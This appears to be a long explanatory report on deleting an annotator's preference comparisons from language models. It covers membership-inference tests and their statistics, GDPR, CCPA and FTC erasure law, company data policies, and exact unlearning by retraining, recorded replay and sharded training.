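*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) introduces the active data reconstruction attack (ADRA). The tester uses reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to reproduce the rest of a text from its opening. The model should recover texts more readily if it has seen them before. Yin and colleagues tested this on pretraining, supervised and distillation data, but not on comparisons or RLVR prompts.

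Several of the highest scores come from data where members and non-members differ in other ways:

| Test | How the non-members differ from the members | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ADRA, competition mathematics | From a later year | 0.86 |
| ADRA, Wikipedia | Chosen to limit differences due to date | 0.61 |
| Self-Critique, mathematics | From a different benchmark | 0.75 |
| Self-Critique, *OLMo-Detect* | Matched | 0.47 |
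| Min-kNN Distance, four public models | From different benchmarks | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Min-kNN Distance, four test models | New puzzles made by the same procedure | 0.57 to 0.80 |

Self-Critique, a 2025 test built for reinforcement learning, compares how uncertain a model is at each step of two answers. Its score is the clearest example of one that did not hold up, although the 0.47 covers DPO data as well as RLVR data. ADRA's drop is harder to interpret because the mathematics problems came from supervised training and the Wikipedia articles came from pretraining, where each record tends to leave less trace. Min-kNN Distance kept most of its accuracy when the puzzles all came from one procedure.

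*OLMo-Detect* reports one very high score for RLVR data, an average of 0.90 for its more effective tests on prompts built from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But OLMo 2 had trained on the GSM8K problems at an earlier stage, so the tests may have detected that earlier training.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test correctly flags 80% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members. A user runs it on 10,000 old prompts and responses, of which the company used 1%. The test flags 80 of the 100 members, but also 990 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged records are members, so a positive result is right about 7.5% of the time.

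This would be a good test by the standards of the field. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of members with a 10% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUC of 0.93, the same as PREMIA's on Stack Exchange. Under that assumption, a test with an AUC of 0.68 would catch only 27% of members at the same false-alarm rate, and 2.6% of its positive results would be correct.

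The probability that a comparison was used, given a positive test result, depends heavily on what the tester knew beforehand. If vendor B's delivery records already suggest a 50% chance that the company used a comparison, a positive result from the first test raises it to 89%. In a dispute, the contract and the delivery records may therefore matter more than the test.

A stricter threshold also makes positive results more reliable, though it misses most members. At a reported false-alarm rate of 0.1%, DIBA caught 7% to 15% of members. If 1% of candidates were members, 42% to 61% of its positive results would be correct. But Liu and colleagues' evaluation used only about 500 prompts, too few to measure such a low false-alarm rate with any precision.

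Selective reporting weakens a positive result as evidence. At a 10% false-alarm rate, someone who tests one unused comparison against 20 unrelated models should expect about two false alarms, and could present either as evidence that the comparison was used. Anyone assessing the claim needs to know how many tests the person ran and whether they fixed the threshold in advance.

A negative result may be even weaker evidence. For an RLHF policy with an AUC of 0.52, a test that flags 10% of non-members would flag about 11% of members. A company could not use a negative result from this test to show that it had left the comparison out, or rely on that result alone to show that a deletion had worked.

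A regulator that can demand records would do better to ask for the lineage record and the dataset hashes than to rely on a membership test. The test could still help it decide which companies to ask.

### Testing all 200 comparisons together

The annotator's question is really about a whole contribution. Averaging the scores of 200 comparisons cancels much of the noise in each one, so a signal too weak to identify any single member can become visible. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and are independent, the AUC for a group of $n$ is:

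$$\mathrm{AUC}_n = \Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_1)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\mathrm{AUC}_1$ is the AUC for one comparison. The result is the chance that 200 used comparisons have a higher average score than 200 unused ones.

One person's comparisons are unlikely to be independent, because they share subjects and writing style and reflect the same tastes. If their scores have an average correlation of 0.05, 200 comparisons provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones.

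| AUC for one comparison | 200 independent comparisons | 200 with a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | Above 0.99 | 0.86 |

These are calculations, not experimental results. Feng and colleagues mention dataset inference, an existing method for testing whole datasets, but do not apply it to comparisons. The 600 rows the company stores for the annotator's 200 choices would add little, because the three rows from each choice share a winning response.

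Pooling removes noise but not bias. If the annotator's prompts are longer or more personal than the non-members used for comparison, all 200 scores may shift in the same direction, and averaging them makes the wrong result look more certain. The shift can be large. When *OLMo-Detect* stopped matching members to non-members, the AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 for a simple probability test and fell by 0.31 for Zlib.

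The safest control group is one set aside in advance. The annotator, or vendor B, could collect 400 comparisons, deliver a random 200, and keep the other 200 private. Both halves would then come from the same person and period, under the same instructions, so a consistent difference in their scores would be hard to explain except by training. Even so, if the AUC for a single comparison is 0.55 and the scores are uncorrelated, the difference would pass the usual 5% significance threshold only about 55% of the time.

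## What the law and company policies require to be deleted

Whether a company has to delete a comparison depends on who is asking, which law applies and what the company promised. A membership test may be evidence that the company used the comparison, but not that it has to delete it. The duty to erase stored records is fairly clear, but lawyers disagree about whether it extends to the model's weights. No published ruling or order appears to have decided this for preference data.

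### Whose data a comparison contains

The GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. One comparison can contain the personal data of several people.

| Who is asking | What is plausibly their personal data | Is the bare label? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Worker ID, survey profile, times, comments, any prompt they wrote | Yes while someone can link it to them, probably not afterwards |
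| Product user | Account details, the conversation, the rating | The same |
| Person described in a prompt | Statements about them in the prompt and both responses | Usually not |

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest that even a bare label such as "B preferred" can be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data and also information about the examiner. An annotator who judges two responses is in much the same position as the examiner. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court described a person's opinions as necessarily closely linked to that person. But it held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

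The label is therefore the annotator's personal data for a company that holds the key to the pseudonyms. It may not be personal data for the university that received prefs-7 without the key, unless the prompts identify the annotator. If the company wrote the prompt and permanently destroys the link to the annotator, the label is probably no longer anyone's personal data. The company could then keep training on the annotator's judgement, which the annotator may not have intended.

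The father with dementia has rights of his own. His diagnosis is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, though he is identifiable only if the annotator is or if the text itself identifies him. In its guidance *Annotating data* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, explains that a label attached to somebody's data is often personal data too, so a company that erases the data must also erase the label. CNIL means labels such as a diagnosis attached to a blood test. A preference between two ways of greeting the father reveals nothing about him. If a prompt asked whether a named councillor took bribes, and the annotator preferred the response that said yes, the label would be much closer to a statement about the councillor.

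The annotator also needs to know whom to ask. If a vendor builds a dataset to a customer's specification, CNIL treats the vendor as the customer's subcontractor, so the customer is responsible for the data. A vendor that sells ready-made datasets has duties of its own. In *Informing data subjects* (2026), CNIL counts data from people contracted to help create a training dataset as collected directly from them. Companies must tell these people how they will use the data.

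### When the GDPR gives a right to erasure

Article 17 does not let people delete their data simply because they want to. At least one of six grounds has to apply:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
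- Another law requires erasure.
- The company collected the data from a child through an online service.

For most annotators the outcome depends on the legal basis the company chose for training.

| Legal basis for training | How the annotator can obtain erasure | The company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Withdraw it at any time | Training before the withdrawal remains lawful |
| Legitimate interest | Object, giving reasons from their own situation | It has compelling grounds to continue |
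| Contract with the annotator | Show that the company no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully | It still needs the data |

If consent is the legal basis for processing the data, a consent form cannot set a deadline for withdrawing it. Research projects often ask for consent for ethical reasons but rely on a different legal basis, so a deadline like PRISM's may be valid.

Article 17 also has exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims, and research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. The research exception could help a university that maintains a public preference dataset, but removing 200 comparisons from 300,000 would rarely seriously impair research. The exception for legal claims can override a deletion promise to all users. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones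 that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

The company has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex.

### Whether the model contains personal data

The right to erasure applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that language models contain none, because their weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, a person can ask a company to correct or block outputs but cannot demand erasure from the weights.

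The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected any such general rule that December. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account every means that the company or anyone else could reasonably be expected to use:

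1. Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, even by accident.

The EDPB's opinion also mentions membership inference as a way to get information from a model. The opinion is guidance for authorities and does not discuss preference data.

Under this test, the company would have to assess each model separately. DPO run 41 trained directly on the annotator's text, so it is the most likely to reproduce a sentence about the father. The policies from runs 44 and 45 learned from their own rollouts, so they are less likely to do so, but they could still repeat something from the prompt. RM-6 outputs only a score, not text.

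The test concerns information about a person, not that person's influence on the model. Suppose the annotator's labels made run 41 slightly gentler towards people with ill parents. Nobody could learn from this that the annotator exists, so the model could be anonymous even though the annotator changed it. A model could also memorise the annotator's prompt even if the label had no measurable effect. Measuring influence with data attribution methods therefore does not settle the legal question, and neither does counting the comparisons the person supplied.

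In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL recommends that companies have an internal procedure that uses carefully chosen prompts to check what a generative model has retained about a person. The person can supply text to help. If the company cannot rule out memorisation, it should tell the person so.

### If the company trained on the data unlawfully

The consequences are more serious if the company had no legal basis for using the comparisons, for instance because its consent form covered research but not commercial training. According to the EDPB, an authority can fine the company, temporarily limit its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. It has to consider whether this is proportionate, given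 the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and the cost. It may also consider that the company could fix the problem by retraining.

An order to destroy a model over one annotator's 200 comparisons would therefore be surprising. The case for retraining would be much stronger if the same faulty consent form covered all 40,000 comparisons from vendor B. Good lineage records also help, because a company that can separate the unlawful records from the rest has less reason to fear losing the whole dataset.

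The EDPB also expects another company that deploys the model to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, especially if an authority or court has already found a breach. But if the developer can show that the model is now anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach does not make it unlawful.

### The dispute over retraining

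Divija Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, argues in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that a company should delete the source data everywhere and exclude the person from future training runs, fine-tuning and feedback loops, but need not retrain existing models. Many privacy teams already take this approach. A company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, while unlearning is not yet reliable enough to base compliance on. Retraining would also do little for the person's privacy, because one person's influence is spread across billions of weights.

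The argument applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and evaluation shows that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota treats a planned retraining as an option again. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement action has tested this position.

Grasshoff and colleagues report that Juliussen and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee, so Article 17 gives people a legal basis to ask for it. *Forget Me Not?* (2026), by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, explains why the influence of data might matter even when no record can be extracted. Privacy law aims to give people control over their information, and they lose some of that control if their data continues to shape what a model produces. Hutson and colleagues want remedies in proportion to the harm, with unlearning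 as one of several, rather than retraining in every case.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, considers retraining the most effective remedy but allows a company to refuse if the cost is disproportionate. For example, a company may in principle reject a public figure's request to be removed from a large language model trained on many public sources. But if a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim, the company must in principle offer a solution. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the information as well as the cost. It warns that a refusal justified today may not be justified once unlearning improves.

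Where retraining is proportionate, the company can handle requests in batches. Until the company retrains, or if retraining remains disproportionate, CNIL recommends output filters that are hard to circumvent. It prefers a general filter for personal data to a blacklist of people who have objected, partly because a blacklist could make it easier to identify the people on it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kota's position fits the EDPB's test well if the company has checked for memorisation, because a model without personal data has nothing for Article 17 to erase. The argument that influence is diluted is weaker. It holds for an annotator who shared everyone's taste for longer responses, but a few labels on a rare topic can have a real effect. Juliussen and colleagues are right that retraining gives the strongest guarantee, but that doesn't show that the model contained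 personal data. An argument based on influence alone would succeed only if a court extended the meaning of personal data or lawmakers created a broader right.

Excluding the annotator's comparisons from future runs also takes more than removing them from the dataset. If the company removes the 200 comparisons from prefs-7 but uses RM-6 to score the next model's rollouts, the annotator's choices will influence that model too. To match Kota's description, the exclusion would have to cover the reward model and any labels it produced. Otherwise, the company would have to tell the annotator that these are not covered.

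### Changes under negotiation in the EU

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces EU governments' October negotiating position. Three of the GDPR changes they back in it could affect an annotator's request. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), negotiations cannot start until Parliament settles its own position, probably in February 2027.

A new Article 88bis would confirm that companies can develop AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Annotators would then more often have to object and give reasons instead of withdrawing consent. KIberblick reports that the right to object would apply whatever legal basis the company uses. That could help annotators whose data a company processes under a contract, since the right does not currently cover them. But the campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the promised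 safeguards already apply and that the article would let companies use almost any personal data for AI.

Training data could contain sensitive data, such as the father's diagnosis, only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, suppress it by keeping it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The third change concerns pseudonyms. The European Commission had proposed that data should not count as personal for a holder who cannot identify the person, a proposal that the law firm Taylor Wessing links to the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data. But KIberblick notes that part of the idea returns in a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. A company that bought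 comparisons without the key linking pseudonyms to annotators might then tell the annotator to ask vendor B instead. This would not work if the company was processing the data for someone else, or if the prompts identified the annotator.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents ask larger businesses to delete personal information collected from them. Since 2023 it has also covered workers and contractors, so it can apply to paid annotators as well as product users. It helps people described in prompts less, because the company collected that information from someone else.

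A business does not have to delete information that it needs for certain purposes, such as security, legal obligations or some research. It may also keep information for internal uses that the person would reasonably expect. A company might argue that somebody paid to compare responses expects it to train models on the results. That argument seems weaker for a user who pressed a thumbs-up button without reading the terms.

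A 2024 amendment, in force since January 2025, adds that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. The practical question, similar to the EDPB's, is therefore whether a model can reproduce the annotator's prompt. If it can, the deletion right may apply to the model. The amendment probably doesn't help an annotator whose data only made the model gentler. It also does not specify how a business should delete information from a model. State regulations generally let businesses satisfy a deletion request by de-identifying the information instead of erasing it.

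An annotator in Kenya who works for an American company may have no rights under the CCPA or the GDPR, though Kenya has its own data protection law.

### Orders to destroy models in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has gone further in practice than European regulators. In several cases it has required companies to destroy models or algorithms as well as the data used to build them, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement.

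| Case | What the FTC objected to | What had to go besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception | Algorithms and equations derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition, and keeping photos after they deactivated their accounts | Models and algorithms developed with users' photos |
| WW International, 2022 | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from it |
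| Ring, 2023 | Letting staff view customers' private videos and using videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition without reasonable safeguards | Models and algorithms developed with the images |

None of these cases involved preference data or a language model. Most were settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the remedy can go. The FTC acts on unfair or deceptive conduct, and an individual cannot use these orders to demand that a company delete a model.

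Everalbum is the closest parallel to the annotator's case, because the company promised to delete data and did not. If a company told annotators that it would remove their choices from its models on request, then erased only their stored records, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. A company that promised only to erase stored records would be safer.

A 2023 settlement with Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant imposed a milder remedy. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests. Amazon paid $25 million, and the order barred it from using voice data covered by deletion requests to create or improve data products. This remedy seems closer to Kota's exclusion from future training than to the destruction of existing models.

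### What the companies promise

The table gives the consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of late 2025. At that time, none of the three trained on business customers' data by default. The companies change their terms often, so anyone making a request should check the current versions.

| | Use of rated conversations | How long the company keeps them | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|---|
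| OpenAI, ChatGPT | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Removes the stored chat unless OpenAI has already de-identified it or must keep it for legal or security reasons |
| Anthropic, Claude | May train on the whole conversation | Up to five years | Keeps deleted chats out of future training, but does not change models already trained |
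| Google, Gemini | May use feedback and human-reviewed chats to improve its models | Up to three years if people review the chat | Removes saved activity, but not copies that people have reviewed |

If a user has switched off training in ChatGPT but then rates one answer, the rating may still allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, including personal details such as a relative's illness.

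Deleting a chat from the history may leave behind the copy saved with the user's rating. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed chats from the account. This protects the user if the data leaks, but makes the conversation harder to find when the user asks for deletion.

Anthropic was the most explicit about existing models, saying that if a user withdrew permission, their data would stay in models already trained and in training runs already under way. OpenAI warned in its privacy policy that it might be unable to correct false information about a person in a model. It offered instead to remove the information from ChatGPT's outputs, which suppresses the information without deleting it from the model. None of the three companies offered to retrain a model because one user had deleted a rated conversation.

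Paid annotators have contracts instead of these terms. There seems to be no good survey of such contracts, but the participation agreement for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks, for example, assigns ownership of the work to the customer who requested it. A clause like this determines who can sell or publish the labels. But workers cannot waive their GDPR rights by contract, so a company that owns a comparison may still have to erase the personal data in it.

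### What to do with the 200 comparisons

When an annotator asks for their data to be deleted, the company should stop using their rows and restrict access to them, but not erase them immediately, because it needs them to search its models for memorised text and perhaps to remove their influence. It can't keep the rows indefinitely for this purpose, so it should decide what to do about the models within the month it has to reply. Its reply should state separately what it did with the stored data and with the models, as CNIL recommends.

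If the company erases the rows, it also has to notify the university that received prefs-7. It has a further duty for the public checkpoint from run 45 only if that checkpoint contains personal data. The company would then have to take reasonable steps to tell others who use the checkpoint about the request, and to publish a corrected version if it makes one.

The table assumes that the GDPR applies, except where it names another law.

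| What the company finds | Stored comparisons | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
| A ground for erasure applies, and tests find no personal data in the models | Erase them, notify recipients and exclude them from future runs | No clear duty to retrain, though the point is untested |
| A ground applies, and run 41 reproduces the question about the father | The same | Retrain if proportionate, and filter the outputs in the meantime |
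| The company had no legal basis for training | Erase them without waiting for an order | Assess every affected model, since an authority can order retraining or erasure |
| No ground for erasure applies | May keep them, but must explain the refusal | No duty to change them |
| The company cannot tell which rows are the annotator's | Ask for details that would identify them, then search again | Test with any text the annotator can supply |
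| A court has ordered the company to preserve the data | Keep them locked away and out of training until the order ends | Decide separately, on the same tests as above |
| The company promised to remove the data from its models | Erase them | Keep the promise, or risk an FTC case in the US |
| Only California law applies | Erase or de-identify them unless an exception applies | Act if a model can output the annotator's personal information |

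## Removing comparisons by retraining

The surest way to remove the annotator's comparisons from a model is to retrain it without them. The company then does not have to measure what is left in the weights, because it can point to the data it trained on. Liu (2024) summarizes this in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* as "the algorithm is the proof". Retraining takes compute, and the amount depends largely on what the company recorded and how it arranged its data before anyone asked for a deletion.

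### What counts as exact

Exact unlearning has a formal definition, which Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, take from earlier work by Ginart and colleagues. In slightly simplified notation, an unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if, for every dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and every record $z$ in it:

$$U\big(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}),\, z\big) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{z\})$$

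$\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, so $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ is the model the company has now. The $d$ over the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution. Their weights can differ, since even two runs on identical data usually produce different weights. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data with a new random seed automatically satisfies the definition.

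Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use much the same definition and conclude that a model's weights alone cannot prove a deletion. Training twice on the same data can produce different weights, and training on two different datasets can produce the same model.

The definition doesn't specify what $\mathcal{A}$ does when a record is missing. Suppose the reward model with one weight learns from four comparisons, in two batches of two, that all favour the longer response. The weight starts at 0, the step size is 1, and each update uses the sum of the gradients in the batch. If the company deletes the second comparison, it can close the gap, which moves the third comparison into the first batch, or leave the slot empty.

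| | First batch | Second batch | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closed ("repacked") | Comparisons 1 and 3 | Comparison 4 | 1.269 |
| Slot kept, with zero weight | Comparison 1 | Comparisons 3 and 4 | 1.255 |

Both models were trained on the same three comparisons, and neither is wrong. In a real run, repacking can also change the number of updates, the learning rate applied to each comparison, and the random numbers used in training. *Unlearning at Scale* tested four deletions on a small language model, and each time repacking gave different weights from keeping the slots. A company that promises an exact result therefore has to say which procedure it means.

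### What has to be redone

For DPO run 41, the company repeats the run without the annotator's rows, starting from the model as it was before preference training. If the company trained the reference model on the preferred responses, it has to retrain that model too.

RLHF takes more steps, and their order matters:

1. Retrain the reward model RM-6 without the annotator's comparisons, starting from the language model it grew out of.
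2. Repeat runs 44 and 45 from their starting points, with new rollouts and new scores. If the runs used a value function copied from RM-6, copy it again from the new reward model.
3. Redo any labels that RM-6 gave to other data, and any model trained on those labels.
4. Repeat every later training stage that started from one of these policies.

Removing comparisons by retraining doesn't require repeating pretraining, which usually takes far more data and uses no comparisons. Retraining is therefore a much more realistic way to remove an annotator's comparisons than to remove someone's blog from the pretraining data. The later preference training comes, the less the developer has to repeat. In the Amazon team's recipe, RLHF is the last of eight stages, so the company would repeat only that stage and the training of its reward model. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 would have to repeat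 DPO, the training of the reward model and three rounds of RLVR.

Retraining can be expensive when it includes long reinforcement-learning stages, and so can the work around it. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, explain that developers who want to update one skill in a finished model have to retrain on all the skills together and tune the data mixture again. Deleting 200 comparisons should not require a new mixture, but the company would still have to repeat its safety tests on every replacement model.

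### Replaying a recorded run

*Unlearning at Scale* presents a system that repeats a run exactly, with the deleted records' slots kept and given zero weight. The developer has to install it before training. During the run, the system writes a 32-byte log record for each microbatch, a small group of examples that the program processes at once before combining several groups into one update:

| Field | Bytes |
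|---|---|
| Tag for checking which examples were in the microbatch, and their order | 8 |
| Random seed | 8 |
| Learning rate | 4 |
| Number of the update it belongs to | 4 |
| Length of the microbatch | 2 |
| Flags, including whether this microbatch completes an update | 2 |
| Checksum to detect damage | 4 |

A separate file lists the example IDs in order, and the system periodically saves checkpoints of the weights and the optimizer's state. For the largest model, the log and the list of IDs together took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. If run 41 processed 300,000 comparisons in microbatches of four, its log records would take up 2.4 megabytes.

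When a deletion request arrives, the system finds the first update that used a deleted example and loads the last checkpoint saved before it. It then repeats the run in the original order, substituting dummy text that adds nothing to the loss wherever a deleted ID comes up. Two rules keep the rest of the calculation unchanged. The program sums the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, so a missing example does not rescale the others, and it skips an update if all of its examples were deleted. Since the replay never reads the deleted text, the company can erase the rows before retraining, which it cannot do with methods that edit a trained model.

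*Unlearning at Scale* tested the system by running each deletion twice, once with the full data and the deleted slots zeroed, and once from a store that no longer held the deleted rows. The weights and optimizer state from the two runs matched bit for bit, for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on a single GPU.

| Model | Deleted | Original run | Replay, nothing deleted | Replay with the deletion |
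|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Random 5% | 370 s | 320 s | 311 s |
| Pythia 2.8B | Random 5% | 3,183 s | 3,192 s | 3,136 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 examples | 1,723 s | 1,720 s | 1,715 s |

The two runs share most of their code, so comparing them would not reveal an error common to both. The system has also not been tested on a series of deletion requests, or on training spread over many GPUs, which would also require controlling the order in which machines add up their results.

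### Why scattered records force a nearly full replay

The replays in the table saved almost no time because all of them had to start from the beginning. That is what one should expect. Suppose a run passes once over the data and $m$ deleted records lie at random positions in it. They cut the run into $m+1$ stretches, and by symmetry each stretch has the same average length. Only the stretch before the first deleted record is safe to keep, so the expected share to replay is:

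$$1 - \frac{1}{m+1} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The average share of the run that must be repeated is 50% for one deleted record, 95.2% for 20, and 99.5% for the annotator's 200. In a run of 300,000 comparisons, the first of those 200 would appear at around number 1,500 on average. Counting the 558 rows that actually reached prefs-7 raises the share to 99.8%.

The formula assumes a checkpoint just before the first deleted record, but real checkpoints are further apart, so more of the run must be replayed. Making more passes over the data also increases the share to replay, because every record appears in the first pass. With three passes, deleting even one record means replaying 83% of the run on average.

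Replay saves much time only if the deleted records are clustered near the end of training. In one of the Pythia 160M tests with records clustered this way, the system had to repeat 41% of the updates. A company could arrange this by training last on comparisons from people who can still withdraw them, but the data would then be less well shuffled.

### What reinforcement learning would add

*Unlearning at Scale* tested ordinary language-model training, in which the texts are fixed in advance. The same design should work for DPO with little change, because its texts are also fixed, although the system would have to record the reference model as well. The design is harder to apply to RLHF.

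The system can't remove a deleted comparison from run 45 by setting a slot to zero, because the comparison affected the run through RM-6, which scored every rollout from the first update onwards. Every checkpoint saved during the run is therefore affected, and the company has to repeat the whole policy run whether the annotator made one comparison or 200. The $m/(m+1)$ formula only helps with the reward model.

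A repeatable run also has to produce the same rollouts from the same weights and random seeds, which language models do not normally do. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem in September 2025 to the order in which the software running a model adds up numbers. That order depends on how many other requests share the batch, and changing it slightly changes the rounding. In reinforcement learning, this can change one word of a rollout, then the rest of the rollout, and then the updates that follow. Thinking Machines fixed the order and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but the model ran about 61.5% slower.

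The rollouts also usually come from a different program than the one that trains on them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows a large gap between the probabilities the two programs compute for the same text, and makes those probabilities match bit for bit.

The overhead has since fallen steeply. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) get the same agreement while generating rollouts in 1.03 times the normal time per token. Their training also stayed stable where the standard setup collapsed, so developers have a reason to adopt the method apart from deletion. The parts of a replay system for RLHF therefore seem to exist, but nobody appears to have combined them and tested a deletion.

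Exact unlearning does not require bit-for-bit replay. The company could repeat run 45 with new random numbers and still meet the definition. But replay would let an outside auditor run the same calculation and check that the result matches.

### Splitting the data in advance

If scattered records are the problem, a developer can try to confine each record to one part of the system. Bourtoule and colleagues do this with SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

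1. Divide the dataset into shards, with each record in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between them.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for instance by a vote.

To delete a record, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved before the record's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there. With 20 shards, one deletion requires at most about a twentieth of a full run. Slicing saves less, speeding up a single deletion by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, though it saves much more if the record is in one of the last slices.

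The advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A given shard escapes $K$ random deletions with probability $(1-1/S)^K$, where $S$ is the number of shards, so the expected number of shards to retrain is:

$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right]$$

With 20 shards, 20 deletions affect about 12.8 shards on average and 60 affect about 19.1, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the gains disappear above roughly three requests per shard. If the annotator's 200 comparisons are scattered at random, they will almost certainly affect all 20 shards. Using more shards would help, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this also increases the resources needed for training and storage.

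Splitting the data into shards also lowers accuracy, because each model sees less of it. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points on two simple classification tasks, but over 19 points on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 categories. The loss was much smaller when they started from an already trained model. In a test with ten shards on another image dataset, it was about four points by a strict measure of accuracy and under one by a lenient measure. Preference training also starts from a trained model, so its losses may be closer to these smaller ones, though there seems to be no published test of SISA on comparisons.

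SISA suits a reward model better than a policy. Twenty reward models can each score a response, and the developer can average the scores after putting them on a common scale. To combine 20 policies, the developer would have to run all of them at once and combine their probabilities for every word. But sharding the reward model makes only the part of RLHF that takes less compute easy to repair. Retraining one of the 20 reward models changes the average scores, so exact deletion still requires training the policy again.

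The guarantee also rests on a less obvious assumption, that people decide whether to request deletion without looking at how earlier deletions changed the model. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of Alice, who asks only after an updated model starts repeating her personal information. Her decision depends on the current weights, including those of shards the company will not retrain. Earlier work they cite proved that SISA's guarantee fails in this case. Retraining everything with new random numbers avoids the problem.

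### Keeping each annotator in one shard

A company can put all of one annotator's comparisons in the same shard. The request for 200 deletions then affects one shard instead of 20. Requests from 20 different annotators would affect an average of 12.8 shards.

How much this hurts quality depends on the number of annotators. Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators would give about 180 per shard, enough for a fair mix of preferences, while HH-RLHF's 115 would give fewer than six. If 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, as in Community Alignment, and each shard has six annotators, then in one or two of the 20 shards at least half will prefer paragraphs. Averaging the models evens out much of this imbalance.

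The loss is greater for rare preferences. If one person made nearly all the comparisons about visiting a parent with dementia, 19 of the 20 models will have learned nothing about the subject, and the average will mostly reflect their defaults. The annotator's influence is easy to remove largely because it was small to begin with.

Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping people by how likely they are to ask for deletion, so that most requests affect a few small shards. In a simulation with users from three countries, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that the grouping could also make predictions less fair. With comparisons, this could happen if the preferences of a group that distrusts AI companies were concentrated in the shards that shrink fastest.

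### Adapters and merged models

Newer designs avoid running many full models by giving each part of the data its own small set of added weights. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) use LoRA and tie each layer's added weights (its adapter) to a slice of the data. They train one layer's adapter on slice 1, freeze it, train the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete a record from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones, with no retraining.

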